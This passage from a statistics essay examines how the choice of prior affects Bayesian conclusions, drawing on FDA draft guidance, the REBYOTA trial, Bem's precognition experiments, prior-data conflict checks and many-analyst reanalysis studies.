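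Kadane is right that the label justifies nothing. Berger's simulation is a better reason to accept a default prior, because anyone can repeat it and see how often the intervals miss. A frequentist can accept that reason too, but it does not cover cases where relevant evidence exists. An analyst who ignores the 30 responders out of 100 has also made a choice that needs defending.

### What the FDA asks of a prior

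The FDA's draft guidance deals mainly with large trials meant to establish that a drug is safe and effective. Its recommendations are non-binding, and the agency invited comments on the draft until 13 March 2026.

Companies should describe and justify the whole prior in the trial's protocol. They should also fix the rules for selecting earlier studies before they search for them. The search has to include evidence that casts doubt on the drug, and the protocol should list the sources the company left out and explain why. These requirements address the fear that a company will build its prior from its most favourable results. The FDA adds that deciding how to use earlier trials before anyone knows their results can help, although this is often impossible.

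Companies also have to show how much the prior influences the result. They can report the treatment effect implied by the prior alone, and compare the prior's effective sample size with the size of the new trial. The FDA gives the example of testing a drug in children after it has worked in adults. If the company gave the adult results full weight, the prior alone would often meet the usual criterion for success before the new trial produced any data. The agency therefore suggests a prior centred on a similar benefit but with much more uncertainty.

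Finally, companies should simulate the trial many times, often with two priors. The analysis prior is the one they will use on the real data. The design prior generates the true effects in the simulated trials, and it should include pessimistic cases. The company can then calculate how often the trial would succeed, and in what proportion of the successful trials the drug really worked. Using different priors for the two roles avoids the weakness that de Heide and Grünwald found in Rouder's simulations, which drew the true effects from the same prior as the analysis. The FDA wants simulations in which the drug has no effect, along with the code.

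### Two ways to set the threshold for success

A Bayesian trial is usually considered successful if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds a threshold. The FDA describes two main ways to choose the threshold. It also allows companies to weigh the harms of wrong decisions directly.

One way is to calibrate the threshold to a Type I error rate, usually 2.5% in one direction. In the 20-patient trial, suppose the company uses the flat prior and requires a probability above 97.5% that the drug beats the usual 40% response rate. Twelve responders give 96.5% and thirteen give 98.8%, so the trial needs at least 13 responders to succeed. If the drug is no better than the usual treatment, 2.1% of such trials will have 13 or more responders, which is within the limit. The Bayesian rule is then the same as an ordinary frequentist test. The FDA considers this approach suitable for trials with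 default priors and for complicated designs that change as data come in.

Holding the false positive rate below 2.5% works badly when the prior contains real evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 patients had responded in the earlier trial, and the company gives that trial the weight of 10 patients. Twelve responders are now enough, because the posterior probability that the drug is better than the usual treatment is 98.7%. But a drug that is no better would pass 5.7% of the time. To get back below 2.5%, the company would have to require 13 responders, as it did under the flat prior, so using the earlier trial would have gained nothing.

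The other way is to read the posterior directly. If it gives a 98% probability that the drug works, the company and the FDA decide whether a 2% probability that it does not is small enough. This makes sense only if the prior accurately reflects all the relevant evidence, and the FDA has to agree in advance that calibration is unnecessary.

The FDA advises against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a prior borrows from earlier trials, because it considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that favors an effect by what happens when there is none. A frequentist can reply that regulators most need to worry about the case where there is no effect. The earlier trial's good result may have been a fluke, and one purpose of a new trial is to find out. This reply is strong when a company could run a full second trial, but weaker for rare diseases, where there may be too few patients for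 one.

The trial analysts who wrote in *JAMA* feared that companies' priors would reduce objectivity. Ji reports the opposite complaint from the statistician Frank Harrell. Harrell thinks tying Bayesian decisions to Type I error rates causes confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the drug works.

### The REBYOTA trial

The guidance cites REBYOTA as an example of a prior built from an earlier trial. REBYOTA is a suspension of bacteria from donated human stool, given as an enema to prevent repeated infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a cause of severe diarrhoea. According to an FDA (2022) briefing document, the manufacturer, Rebiotix, had planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. But the FDA had decided in 2013 to let doctors use unapproved stool transplants for this infection, and the company had trouble finding patients willing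 to risk a placebo. The FDA accepted a single phase 3 trial combined with data from a smaller phase 2 trial.

*Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a trial in which treatment counted as successful if a patient had no further *C. difficile* diarrhoea within eight weeks.

| | Placebo | REBYOTA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19.9 points |
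| Phase 3 | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 8.8 points |
| Phase 3, Bayesian estimate | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 points |

The analysts used a hierarchical model, which treats the phase 2 and phase 3 trials as related but not identical and borrows more from phase 2 when the two trials' results agree. The supplement, *RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection*, shows that the prior was centred on a placebo success rate near 50% and on no treatment effect. The phase 2 trial could contribute from 0 to 86 patients. The company knew the phase 2 results when it designed the model, but it fixed the model before anyone saw the phase 3 results.

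The company and the FDA agreed on two thresholds for the posterior probability that REBYOTA was better than placebo. After adjustment for planned early looks at the data, a probability above 0.9993 would count as strongly as two successful trials, and a probability above 0.9750 as strongly as one. The thresholds matched Type I error rates of 0.125% and 2.5%, but only for an analysis that ignored phase 2. The trial combined these frequentist thresholds with a prior that used phase 2 data, so its actual false positive rate was not held at 2.5%.

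The planned analysis gave a probability of 0.986. During its review, the FDA asked the company to use the same rules for including patients in both trials, and the probability rose to 0.991. Both figures were above the lower threshold and below the higher one. The FDA approved REBYOTA in 2022.

Without the phase 2 data, the trial would have failed. With flat priors and only the phase 3 patients, the probability that REBYOTA was better would have been about 0.92, below both thresholds. A conventional one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.075, three times the usual limit of 0.025.

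The case for using phase 2 is good in most respects, since both trials were randomised and placebo-controlled, and the patients whose data the model used had received the same single dose. The weak point is the placebo group. The model raised the estimated benefit from 8.8 to 13.1 points almost entirely by lowering the placebo success rate from 62.4% to 57.5%, towards the phase 2 figure. Most phase 2 patients had had at least two recurrences, while about a third of those in phase 3 had had only one. Khanna and colleagues suggest this as one reason so many phase 3 patients recovered on placebo, since the risk of another infection rises with each recurrence. If they are right, the phase 2 placebo group was a poor guide to the phase 3 patients, and the model should have borrowed less from it.

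## Testing how far the conclusion depends on the prior

The REBYOTA trial would have failed without the phase 2 data in its prior. Comparing the results with and without those data is a small sensitivity analysis, which means repeating an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Sprenger notes that the FDA advised companies as early as 2010 to try different priors in this way.

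A Bayesian can carry out the procedure in four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion at stake and the result that would overturn it.
2. Choose a set of priors that includes the ones informed critics might hold.
3. Recalculate the posterior under each of them.
4. If the conclusion changes somewhere in the set, report where it changes and which assumption is responsible.

### Vitamin C under other priors

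The 21% posterior probability that vitamin C has no effect depended on a starting probability of 50% and on the assumption that the success rate was between 0.1 and 0.9. Berger and Berry vary both limits together. Someone who thinks vitamin C could be marginally useful at best might rule out success rates above 0.6, which raises the posterior probability of no effect to 41%. The table below also shows results for different starting probabilities.

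| Highest success rate considered possible | Bayes factor for an effect | No effect, starting from 10% | No effect, starting from 50% | No effect, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 4% | 28% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3% | 21% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3% | 21% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 4% | 25% | 75% |

If a reader starts with a 50% probability of no effect, that probability never falls below about 21%, whatever the limit. Berger and Berry show that the same bound holds for every prior that is symmetric about 0.5 and never rises as the success rate moves away from it. Any such prior is a weighted mix of even spreads of different widths, so its average likelihood is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest.

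A critic might reject the symmetry, since few people expect vitamin C to make colds worse. If the prior allows only benefits, and larger benefits are never more plausible than smaller ones, the probability of no effect can fall to about 12%. The prior most favourable to vitamin C assigns all the probability of an effect to a success rate of exactly 13/17, the observed rate, and lowers the probability of no effect to 7.5%. Nobody could have justified that prior before seeing the data, and the result is still higher than the p-value of 0.049.

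A reader who starts with a 50% probability that vitamin C does nothing should therefore still give that possibility at least 7%, whatever their prior on the size of the effect. The claim that vitamin C probably works is much less stable, because it depends on the starting probability. With a limit of 0.9, readers who start with a 10% and a 90% probability that it does nothing end at 3% and 71%.

### Bem's precognition experiments

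The dispute over precognition is a harder case. In the first of the nine experiments in Bem's *Feeling the Future* (2011), 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8% when it was not.

Bem used one-sided tests unless he stated otherwise, so he counted only results above chance as evidence. He planned for at least 100 participants per experiment because earlier studies suggested an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, which an experiment that large would detect 80% of the time. His expectation about the effect size thus shaped the frequentist analysis too, through the design of the experiments.

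Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) objected in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that one-sided p-values only slightly below 0.05 are weak support for a claim as extraordinary as Bem's. A two-sided test raises the p-value in the eighth experiment from 0.029 to 0.058. They also thought the experiments were partly exploratory. The first one included several kinds of pictures, and if positive pictures had produced the high score instead of erotic ones, Bem might have explained the result differently.

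To calculate Bayes factors, Wagenmakers and colleagues needed a prior for the size of the effect if precognition exists. They did not feel qualified to make specific assumptions in such a contentious area, so they used a default, the standard Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has much thicker tails than a bell curve. Bem, Utts and Johnson pointed out in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that this prior gives a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, which psychologists call large. They argued that if such effects existed, nobody would be debating whether precognition was real.

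Their own prior was a bell curve centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect lies within 0.5 standard deviations of zero. It gives less than 1% to effects beyond 0.8. The two priors produce these Bayes factors in favour of precognition:

| Experiment | Wide prior (Wagenmakers and colleagues) | Narrow prior (Bem and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
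| 4 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine multiplied | 0.63 | 13,669 |

Sprenger's preprint gives 1012 for the ninth experiment, a misprint for 10.12. The nine figures multiply to roughly 13,669 only with 10.12.

Both sides used a conventional scale on which a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence and one above 10 is strong. Under the wide prior, only the ninth experiment reaches 3, and the nine experiments combined slightly favour the null hypothesis. Under the narrow prior, five experiments reach 3, and the combined evidence for precognition is overwhelming.

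### Why a Bayes factor depends on the spread of the prior

Wagenmakers and colleagues put the starting probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰ for illustration, but the table does not use that figure. The Bayes factors do depend on how the prior spreads probability over possible effect sizes, as in the vitamin C trial. Bem and colleagues warn that readers can overlook this and mistake a Bayes factor for an assessment free of subjective beliefs.

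A simplified version of the first experiment shows how this works. Suppose n people take part and their average score is z standard errors above chance. If the prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ (tau), the Bayes factor for an effect is approximately

exp[(z²/2) × nτ² / (1 + nτ²)] / √(1 + nτ²)

The numerator grows as the prior makes room for effects as large as the observed one. The denominator is a penalty for spreading probability over effects that fit the data badly. With n = 100 and z = 2.5, which is close to Bem's first result, the Bayes factors are:

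| Standard deviation of the prior (τ) | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.23 |

The two-sided p-value is 0.012 in every row. The Bayes factor peaks at 5.5, when τ is about 0.23, and then falls towards zero as the prior widens. A result that a frequentist calls significant can therefore favour the null hypothesis if the prior is wide enough. This is the Lindley–Jeffreys paradox, about which Bem and colleagues quote a textbook's warning that "if you pick a stupid prior, you can get a stupid posterior".

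In a single experiment the width often matters less than this suggests. Tripling τ from 0.3 to 1 reduces the Bayes factor from 5.3 to 2.2, and neither should change many minds. *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, makes a similar point about a narrower default prior now in use. The width mattered more for Bem's results because there were nine experiments. The Bayes factors under the two priors differ by a factor of about three in a typical experiment, which multiplies to about 20,000 over nine.

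Multiplying the Bayes factors also assumes that the true effects in the nine experiments are independent draws from the prior. If the same ability produced the effects in all nine, the first experiment would narrow the range of plausible effects for the rest. An analyst who updated the prior after each experiment would then incur the penalty for a wide prior once instead of nine times. Rouder and Morey, in *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of Bem's ESP claim*, argue that the Bayes factor used by Wagenmakers and colleagues is unsuitable for combining experiments. Their own method gives Bayes factors for precognition of 3.23 with neutral pictures or words, 1.57 with erotic material and about 40 with other emotional material. They consider even 40 to be orders of magnitude too small to overcome reasonable scepticism.

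### What the priors revealed and what they missed

Sprenger identifies three disagreements that the priors exposed: whether researchers may multiply Bayes factors across experiments, how large effects in psychology usually are, and whether the prior should reflect the special nature of parapsychology. The second is a factual question. Bem and colleagues cited a survey of 25,000 social psychology studies that found a small average effect, while Wagenmakers and colleagues cited a survey of two experimental journals that found substantial effects to be as common as small ones.

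The dispute continued anyway. Wagenmakers and colleagues posted a second rebuttal online without submitting it to a journal, as Wagenmakers recounts in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* on the same blog. Bem and three co-authors later produced an analysis of 90 experiments. A sceptic answered it in *Bem is Back* (2014), on a Center for Open Science website, and compared such claims to ducks that dive and resurface.

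New data weakened Bem's claim more than either prior did. In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues repeated his eighth and ninth experiments seven times with 3,289 people and found no effect. The average effect across all attempts to replicate those two experiments was 0.04 standard deviations. The ninth experiment was the only one with substantial evidence for precognition under both priors, so it would have looked like Bem's most secure result in a sensitivity analysis.

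Varying the prior could not have exposed a problem in the data, because both teams started from the same reported numbers. *My email correspondence with Daryl J. Bem about the data*, a post on the blog Replication Index, reports that the article did not mention that its fifth experiment combined two experiments and its sixth combined three. Any decision to combine experiments after seeing their results could make both the p-values and the Bayes factors overstate the evidence. According to the blog, Bem did not comment on this.

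### When opinions converge

Theorems support Savage's view that opinions converge as evidence accumulates, and the best known is by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962). Suppose two people update their beliefs on the same growing body of evidence, and their priors assign probability zero to exactly the same propositions. Then the difference between their posteriors shrinks towards zero for all propositions at once, and both people assign probability 1 to this in advance.

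The condition excludes people who give precognition a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence can move them. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that about 2,000 participants with results like those of Bem's first experiment would give a Bayes factor of about 10²⁴ in favour of precognition, so even someone who started with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would have to believe in it.

But the theorems describe what happens as the evidence grows without limit. They set no minimum speed, as Sprenger points out, so they guarantee nothing about a study of a given size. The reader who began 99% sure that vitamin C has no effect was still 96% sure after 17 pairs. If vitamin C went on winning three pairs in four, this reader would need about 72 pairs in all to fall below 5%. If it won only 51% of pairs, the reader would need more than 60,000. Nobody knows beforehand which of these cases applies.

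As data accumulate, estimates from different priors tend to converge faster than test results do. In the drug trial with 12 responders out of 20, the flat prior gave a response rate of 0.59, and the prior that fully weighted the earlier trial gave 0.35. With 1,200 responders out of 2,000, the two estimates would be 0.60 and 0.59. Bayes factors never lose their dependence on the prior. In the simplified precognition experiment, the prior with τ = 0.3 gives a Bayes factor 2.4 times as large as the prior with τ = 1. If the true effect were 0.25 standard deviations, the ratio would still be about 2.4 after a million participants, although both Bayes factors would by then be so large that the difference would not matter.

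### Whether data can count against a prior

In a small study, the choice of prior can decide the conclusion, so it matters whether evidence can show that a prior was wrong. Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, say that subjective priors "are not open to falsification". Subjective Bayesians fix the prior before they see the data, and changing it afterwards violates coherence. Gelman and Hennig add that such a prior isn't meant as a testable statement about future observations.

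Their example is a Bayesian who judges beforehand that the order of the results is irrelevant, as the analysis of the vitamin C trial assumed. The results are then 20 failures, 20 successes and 10 more failures, in that order. Anyone would suspect that something had changed during the experiment, but a coherent Bayesian who gave that possibility zero probability cannot start considering it now. Gelman and Hennig mention a partial remedy from Philip Dawid, in which Bayesians whose past predictions have matched the facts badly could adjust their future priors, even if this made them somewhat less coherent.

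Quentin Gronau and Wagenmakers disagree in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, another post on Bayesian Spectacles. A prior and a likelihood together predict the probability of each possible result, and a Bayes factor can score those predictions. Their example is an experiment that Emily Rosa designed when she was nine. Practitioners of therapeutic touch, who claim to feel a "human energy field", had to say which of their hands Rosa's hand was hovering over. In the first stage they were right in 70 of 150 attempts, slightly below chance.

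Gronau and Wagenmakers imagine three believers with different priors for the success rate. One considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, a cautious one expects rates just above a half, and an optimist expects rates around three quarters. The data were 7 times as probable under pure guessing as under the first prior, 5 times as probable as under the cautious prior, and 26 times as probable as under the optimistic one. They were therefore about 5 times (26/5) as probable under the cautious prior as under the optimistic one. Someone who considered those two priors equally likely beforehand should now give the cautious one a probability of 84%.

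The statistician Christian Robert objects that choosing the best prior in this way and then analysing the same data with it would use the data twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree and say they only want to grade the priors.

By the same score, the narrow prior of Bem and colleagues predicted the nine precognition experiments about 20,000 times as well as the wide one. This supports their complaint that the wide prior put too much probability on absurdly large effects. It is not evidence that precognition exists, because errors in the experiments could also produce small positive results.

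Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that data can count against a prior, but their method only compares priors with each other, so it can't show that all of them are bad. In Gelman and Hennig's example, a second analyst who had allowed for changes over time would score far better than the first. If nobody had thought of that possibility, the scores would not reveal the mistake.

### Checks for conflict between prior and data

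A prior can also be checked without comparing it to a rival prior. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) says that a prior conflicts with the data when it puts all its probability on parameter values that fit the data badly. In 1980, George Box proposed checking a model by asking how surprising the data are under its own predictions. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov adapted the idea in 2006 to check the prior itself, as *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains.

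In the drug trial, the analyst uses the prior to calculate how probable each number of responders, from 0 to 20, was before the trial began. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed 12. A small total means that the data were surprising under the prior.

| Prior | Probability of exactly 12 responders | Total for results no more probable |
|---|---|---|
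| Flat | 4.8% | 100% |
| Earlier trial, weight of 10 patients | 2.7% | 9% |
| Earlier trial, full weight of 100 patients | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The third prior looks mistaken, but the second doesn't seriously conflict with the data. This supports the analyst's decision to discount the earlier trial, although it can't show that 10 was the right weight.

The total in the last column is a p-value for a hypothesis that includes the prior. It includes the probability of results that did not occur, which is what Berger and Berry object to in frequentist p-values. Bayesians who use this check are using a frequentist method, and those who strictly follow the likelihood principle can defend this only by keeping criticism of a model separate from inference within it.

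When the check finds a conflict, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends replacing the prior with a weaker one, unless there is clearly enough data to overwhelm the original. To a strict Bayesian this looks like cheating, since the data have influenced the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) argues that replacing the prior is no worse than revising any other part of a model after a failed check. It also describes how analysts can set out a series of priors beforehand and move along it until the conflict disappears.

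Passing the check is only weak support for a prior. The flat prior always scores 100%, because it makes all results equally probable. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a very spread-out prior can avoid conflict with the data and still bias the analysis. In the simplified precognition experiment, an effect of 0.25 would never be surprising under a prior with τ = 10, yet under that prior a result with a p-value of 0.012 counts as evidence of about 4 to 1 for the null hypothesis.

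### Who chooses the priors to vary

Frequentists can object that the analyst who chose the prior also chooses the alternatives to it. Both sides in the precognition dispute ran sensitivity analyses, and each found its conclusion stable. Wagenmakers and colleagues tried many other priors and reported that the evidence for precognition was never more than negligible. Bem and colleagues complained that these were all wide Cauchy distributions. A Cauchy distribution with 90% of its probability within 0.5 standard deviations of zero gives a combined Bayes factor of 1,964 for precognition. But Bem and colleagues had varied their own prior only "modestly".

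Sprenger thinks the sceptics' conclusion was more stable, because almost any other width would have made the bell-curve prior less favourable to precognition. Applying the formula to the first experiment confirms that the chosen width was close to the most favourable. But this is weak evidence against the prior. If precognition exists, its effects are probably small, so a prior concentrated on small effects is reasonable even if most other widths give a different answer.

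Mayo's idea of a severe test suggests that a good sensitivity analysis is one that would probably have exposed a dependence on the prior if there was one. Making only small changes to a favourite prior does not meet this standard. The analysis of the vitamin C trial does better, because Berger and Berry's bound covers a whole family of priors and critics can check whether their own prior belongs to it. Analysts can also list alternative priors before they see the data, or ask their opponents to name some.

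The analyst still has to judge which priors to include in the set. If the set included every starting probability for the hypothesis that vitamin C has no effect, the posterior probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the analyst could draw no conclusion about the hypothesis. The analyst therefore needs reasons for leaving some priors out, just as for choosing a single prior.

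## Judging the choices that both schools make

The prior is only one of the choices in an analysis. Frequentists and Bayesians both have to decide which data to exclude, which variables to adjust for, which model to use, how large an effect to plan for and how much evidence to require.

### Choices outside the prior

Suppose the researchers learn that someone in the vitamin C trial had hay fever instead of a cold. They could drop that person's pair, or keep it on the grounds that doctors will misdiagnose some colds too. Dropping it changes both schools' answers:

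| Data analysed | Two-sided p-value | Posterior probability of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 pairs, 13 to 4 | 0.049 | 21% |
| Without a pair that vitamin C won, 12 to 4 | 0.077 | 28% |
| Without a pair that the placebo won, 13 to 3 | 0.021 | 11% |

If we remove one of the pairs that vitamin C won, the posterior probability rises as much as it did when we lowered the highest success rate in the prior from 0.9 to 0.7.

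When a study does not assign treatment at random, analysts adjust for other differences between the groups, such as age. Adjusting for too little leaves the groups unlike each other, and adjusting for something that the treatment itself changes can hide a real effect.

Analysts also choose a model, such as a regression relating an outcome to one or more variables. For yes-or-no outcomes they often use logistic regression, which assumes that each variable multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A treatment that multiplies the odds of recovery by 1.5 would raise a 10% chance to 14% and a 50% chance to 60%. A linear model would add the same number of percentage points for everyone. Data from a small study are rarely enough to tell which model is closer to the truth.

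Frequentists also use beliefs about effect sizes when they plan a study. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a trial of 30 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if vitamin C does better in 75% of pairs. Researchers who expected it to do better in only 65% would need about 90 pairs for the same chance.

In the blog post *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently “subjective”*, Gelman argues that choosing a prior based on background information is no more subjective than choosing to use logistic regression. This is convincing for a prior built from records. The choice of model is in one way more worrying, because extra data reduce the prior's influence on an estimate but do not correct a wrong model. However, the prior is harder to check. Data on thousands of patients can show that a logistic curve fits badly, while a prior for a single treatment effect can be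 checked against only one true value.

Bayesians have to choose a prior in addition to making the choices that both schools make. Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues suggest that the range of decisions about priors, likelihoods, robustness checks and presentation may put some researchers off Bayesian methods.

### Twenty-nine teams, one soccer dataset

Researchers can measure how much such choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether soccer referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question judged the players' skin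 tone from photographs.

Each team planned its own analysis, received comments from other teams that had read its methods but not its results, and could then revise its approach. The organisers expressed every answer as an odds ratio, which here is the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of variables.

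The full range makes the teams' estimates look further apart than most were, because 20 of the 29 lay between 1.18 and 1.48. Their confidence intervals differed more. The largest estimate had an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, while another team's ran from 1.70 to 1.72. These intervals account for chance variation under the chosen model but not for doubts about the model itself. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of reform in statistics, values many-analyst studies because no single analysis can reveal uncertainty about the model.

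Silberzahn and colleagues found little that explained why the teams' estimates differed. The team leaders' prior opinions were only weakly related to their final estimates, with a correlation of 0.14 that could easily be chance. The nine most expert teams had a median estimate of 1.39, against 1.30 for the rest, but their results were just as spread out. Methods that other analysts rated highly gave much the same answers as those they rated poorly. Registering the plans in advance would not have reduced the spread either, since each of the 29 teams would have registered a different plan.

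The teams did find a reason to question the choice some of them had made to adjust for a player's club and league. This adjustment seemed to explain several of the non-significant results, but the dataset recorded only the club a player belonged to when the researchers collected the data, whereas the red cards came from a whole career. The organisers asked ten teams to repeat their analyses without these variables and let them revise their final models. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, likewise trace part of the variation in such studies to avoidable pitfalls rather than legitimate judgement.

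### A hundred published studies

Soccer referees may be an unusually messy subject to study. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* reviewed earlier many-analyst work in the social sciences and found only three papers with comparable estimates, covering five hypotheses in all.

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, picked one claim from each, and had at least five people reanalyse the original data behind each claim. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

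| Result of the reanalyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original study | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |

Every reanalyst agreed with the original authors on 34 of the 100 claims. This happened for nearly half of the claims from experiments and less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. Analysts of experiments usually have fewer variables to choose from.

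The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues expect registering analysis plans to reduce this gap, because it stops authors from picking the most favourable analysis. They expect it to have little effect on how much results vary between analysts.

The reanalysts had read the original papers, which may have made them more likely to use the published method or to look for something new. Nearly all rated their own statistical skills highly, but nobody knows whether their analyses were better or worse than the originals. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI models used as analysts also diverge, with separate runs on the same data often reaching opposite verdicts on a hypothesis.

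The 20 teams in the soccer study do not outweigh the other nine by number alone, because all 29 analyzed the same data. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) warns against pooling such results with standard methods, which assume that each estimate comes from separate data. Pooling 29 independent studies of equal precision would shrink the standard error by a factor of about five because each study adds data, but 29 analyses of the same players add none. If the data contain a bias, all 29 analyses may share it.

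### What the experiments can say about the two schools

Four of the soccer teams used Bayesian methods, and their odds ratios were 0.96, 1.10, 1.31 and 1.71. One of these teams and one frequentist team used a form of logistic regression that allows for repeated observations of the same players or referees, and both adjusted for two further variables. Both estimated an odds ratio of 1.31, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.57 for the Bayesian team and from 1.10 to 1.56 for the frequentist team.

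Van Dongen and colleagues (2019) asked four teams of statisticians, working in different frameworks, to analyse two simple datasets and interpret the results in words. The teams compared two proportions in one dataset and assessed a correlation in the other. They largely agreed in their conclusions but went on arguing just as fiercely about the right framework. Wagenmakers, a co-author, sees tentative support in the study for what he calls, in his blog post *Preprint*, the Fisher–Jeffreys conjecture, which holds that careful analysts will often reach similar conclusions whatever their framework.

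These results count against the simplest frequentist argument. If a scientific conclusion must not depend on who draws it, most of the 100 published claims fail this standard, and priors are not the main reason. But the experiments cannot show that priors are harmless, because nobody assigned analysts to a school at random and eight teams are too few for a comparison. Analysts can also describe their results in the same words when the numbers differ widely. For example, an analyst might call both a p-value of 0.049 and a posterior of 21% modest evidence against the null hypothesis.

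The experiments also cannot test the claim that frequentist methods control error rates. Nobody knows the true odds ratio for the soccer players, so nobody can count how many of the 29 intervals contain it. Testing the claim would require simulated data, where the true value is known.

### Does judgement make every method subjective?

Some people conclude from such findings that frequentists have no right to complain about priors. Mayo calls this the "dirty hands" argument and sets it out in *(Full) Excerpt of Excursion 4 Tour I*, roughly as follows:

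1. People use judgement when they design experiments and choose tests and models.
2. These choices leave room for personal beliefs and aims, so they are subjective.
3. The choices affect whether the data count as evidence for a hypothesis.
4. All statistical inference is therefore at least partly subjective.

Mayo objects that the second step confuses two meanings of "subjective". A choice can be subjective because a person made it, or because nobody else can check how it affected the result. Only the second kind threatens objectivity. In *Objectivity in Statistics*, a post on her blog, she compares a test to a bathroom scale. American scales show pounds by convention, but the reading still depends on how much she weighs.

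Her reply is strongest when others can calculate the effect of a choice. Suppose a researcher measures two unrelated outcomes in a trial of a useless drug, tests both at the 5% level and reports whichever comes out significant. The chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Any reader who knows about both tests can work this out and discount the result, whatever the researcher's motives.

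The statistician Christian Hennig commented under the post that Mayo was too optimistic about "subtracting out" the effects of such choices. No set of checks can distinguish a model's assumptions from every alternative that would lead to a substantially different conclusion. Methods designed to withstand wrong assumptions require further choices, such as how strongly to discount extreme observations. The soccer study supports Hennig. A 5% error rate is calculated within a model, so a team cannot use it to decide whether to treat a referee's decisions about one player as independent.

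Bayesians can make much the same reply about priors. They can recalculate a posterior under another prior as exactly as Mayo can calculate an error rate. That is how critics can tell that the REBYOTA trial would have failed without the phase 2 data. The worry that analysts pick which priors to try applies equally to analysts who try several regression models.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg, whom Mayo quotes, objected that a subjective prior cannot be mistaken, apart from errors of logic. That is true of a prior that only describes somebody's state of mind, but a prior that is a claim about the world, such as "drugs of this kind help about 30% of patients", can be mistaken. Bayesians can therefore adopt Mayo's reply if they give up Lindley's view that no prior is right or wrong.

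### Thresholds and the cost of error

The choice of threshold brings back the problem of inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be.

For a Bayesian, the link between costs and thresholds is exact. Let p be the probability that a treatment works, a the cost of adopting it if it doesn't, and b the cost of rejecting it if it does. The expected cost of adopting it is a(1 − p), and the expected cost of rejecting it is bp. Adopting it is better when

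p > a / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If adopting a useless treatment is 19 times as bad as missing a good one, the threshold is 95%. The first prior for the vitamin C trial gives a probability of about 78% that vitamin C helps. That would be enough to justify a cheap, harmless tablet but not a drug with dangerous side effects.

Frequentists face a similar decision. In the 17-pair trial, also rejecting the null hypothesis at 5 or 12 wins would cut the chance of missing a true success rate of 75% from 43% to 23%, but raise the false positive rate from 4.9% to 14%. The data can't determine which rule is better.

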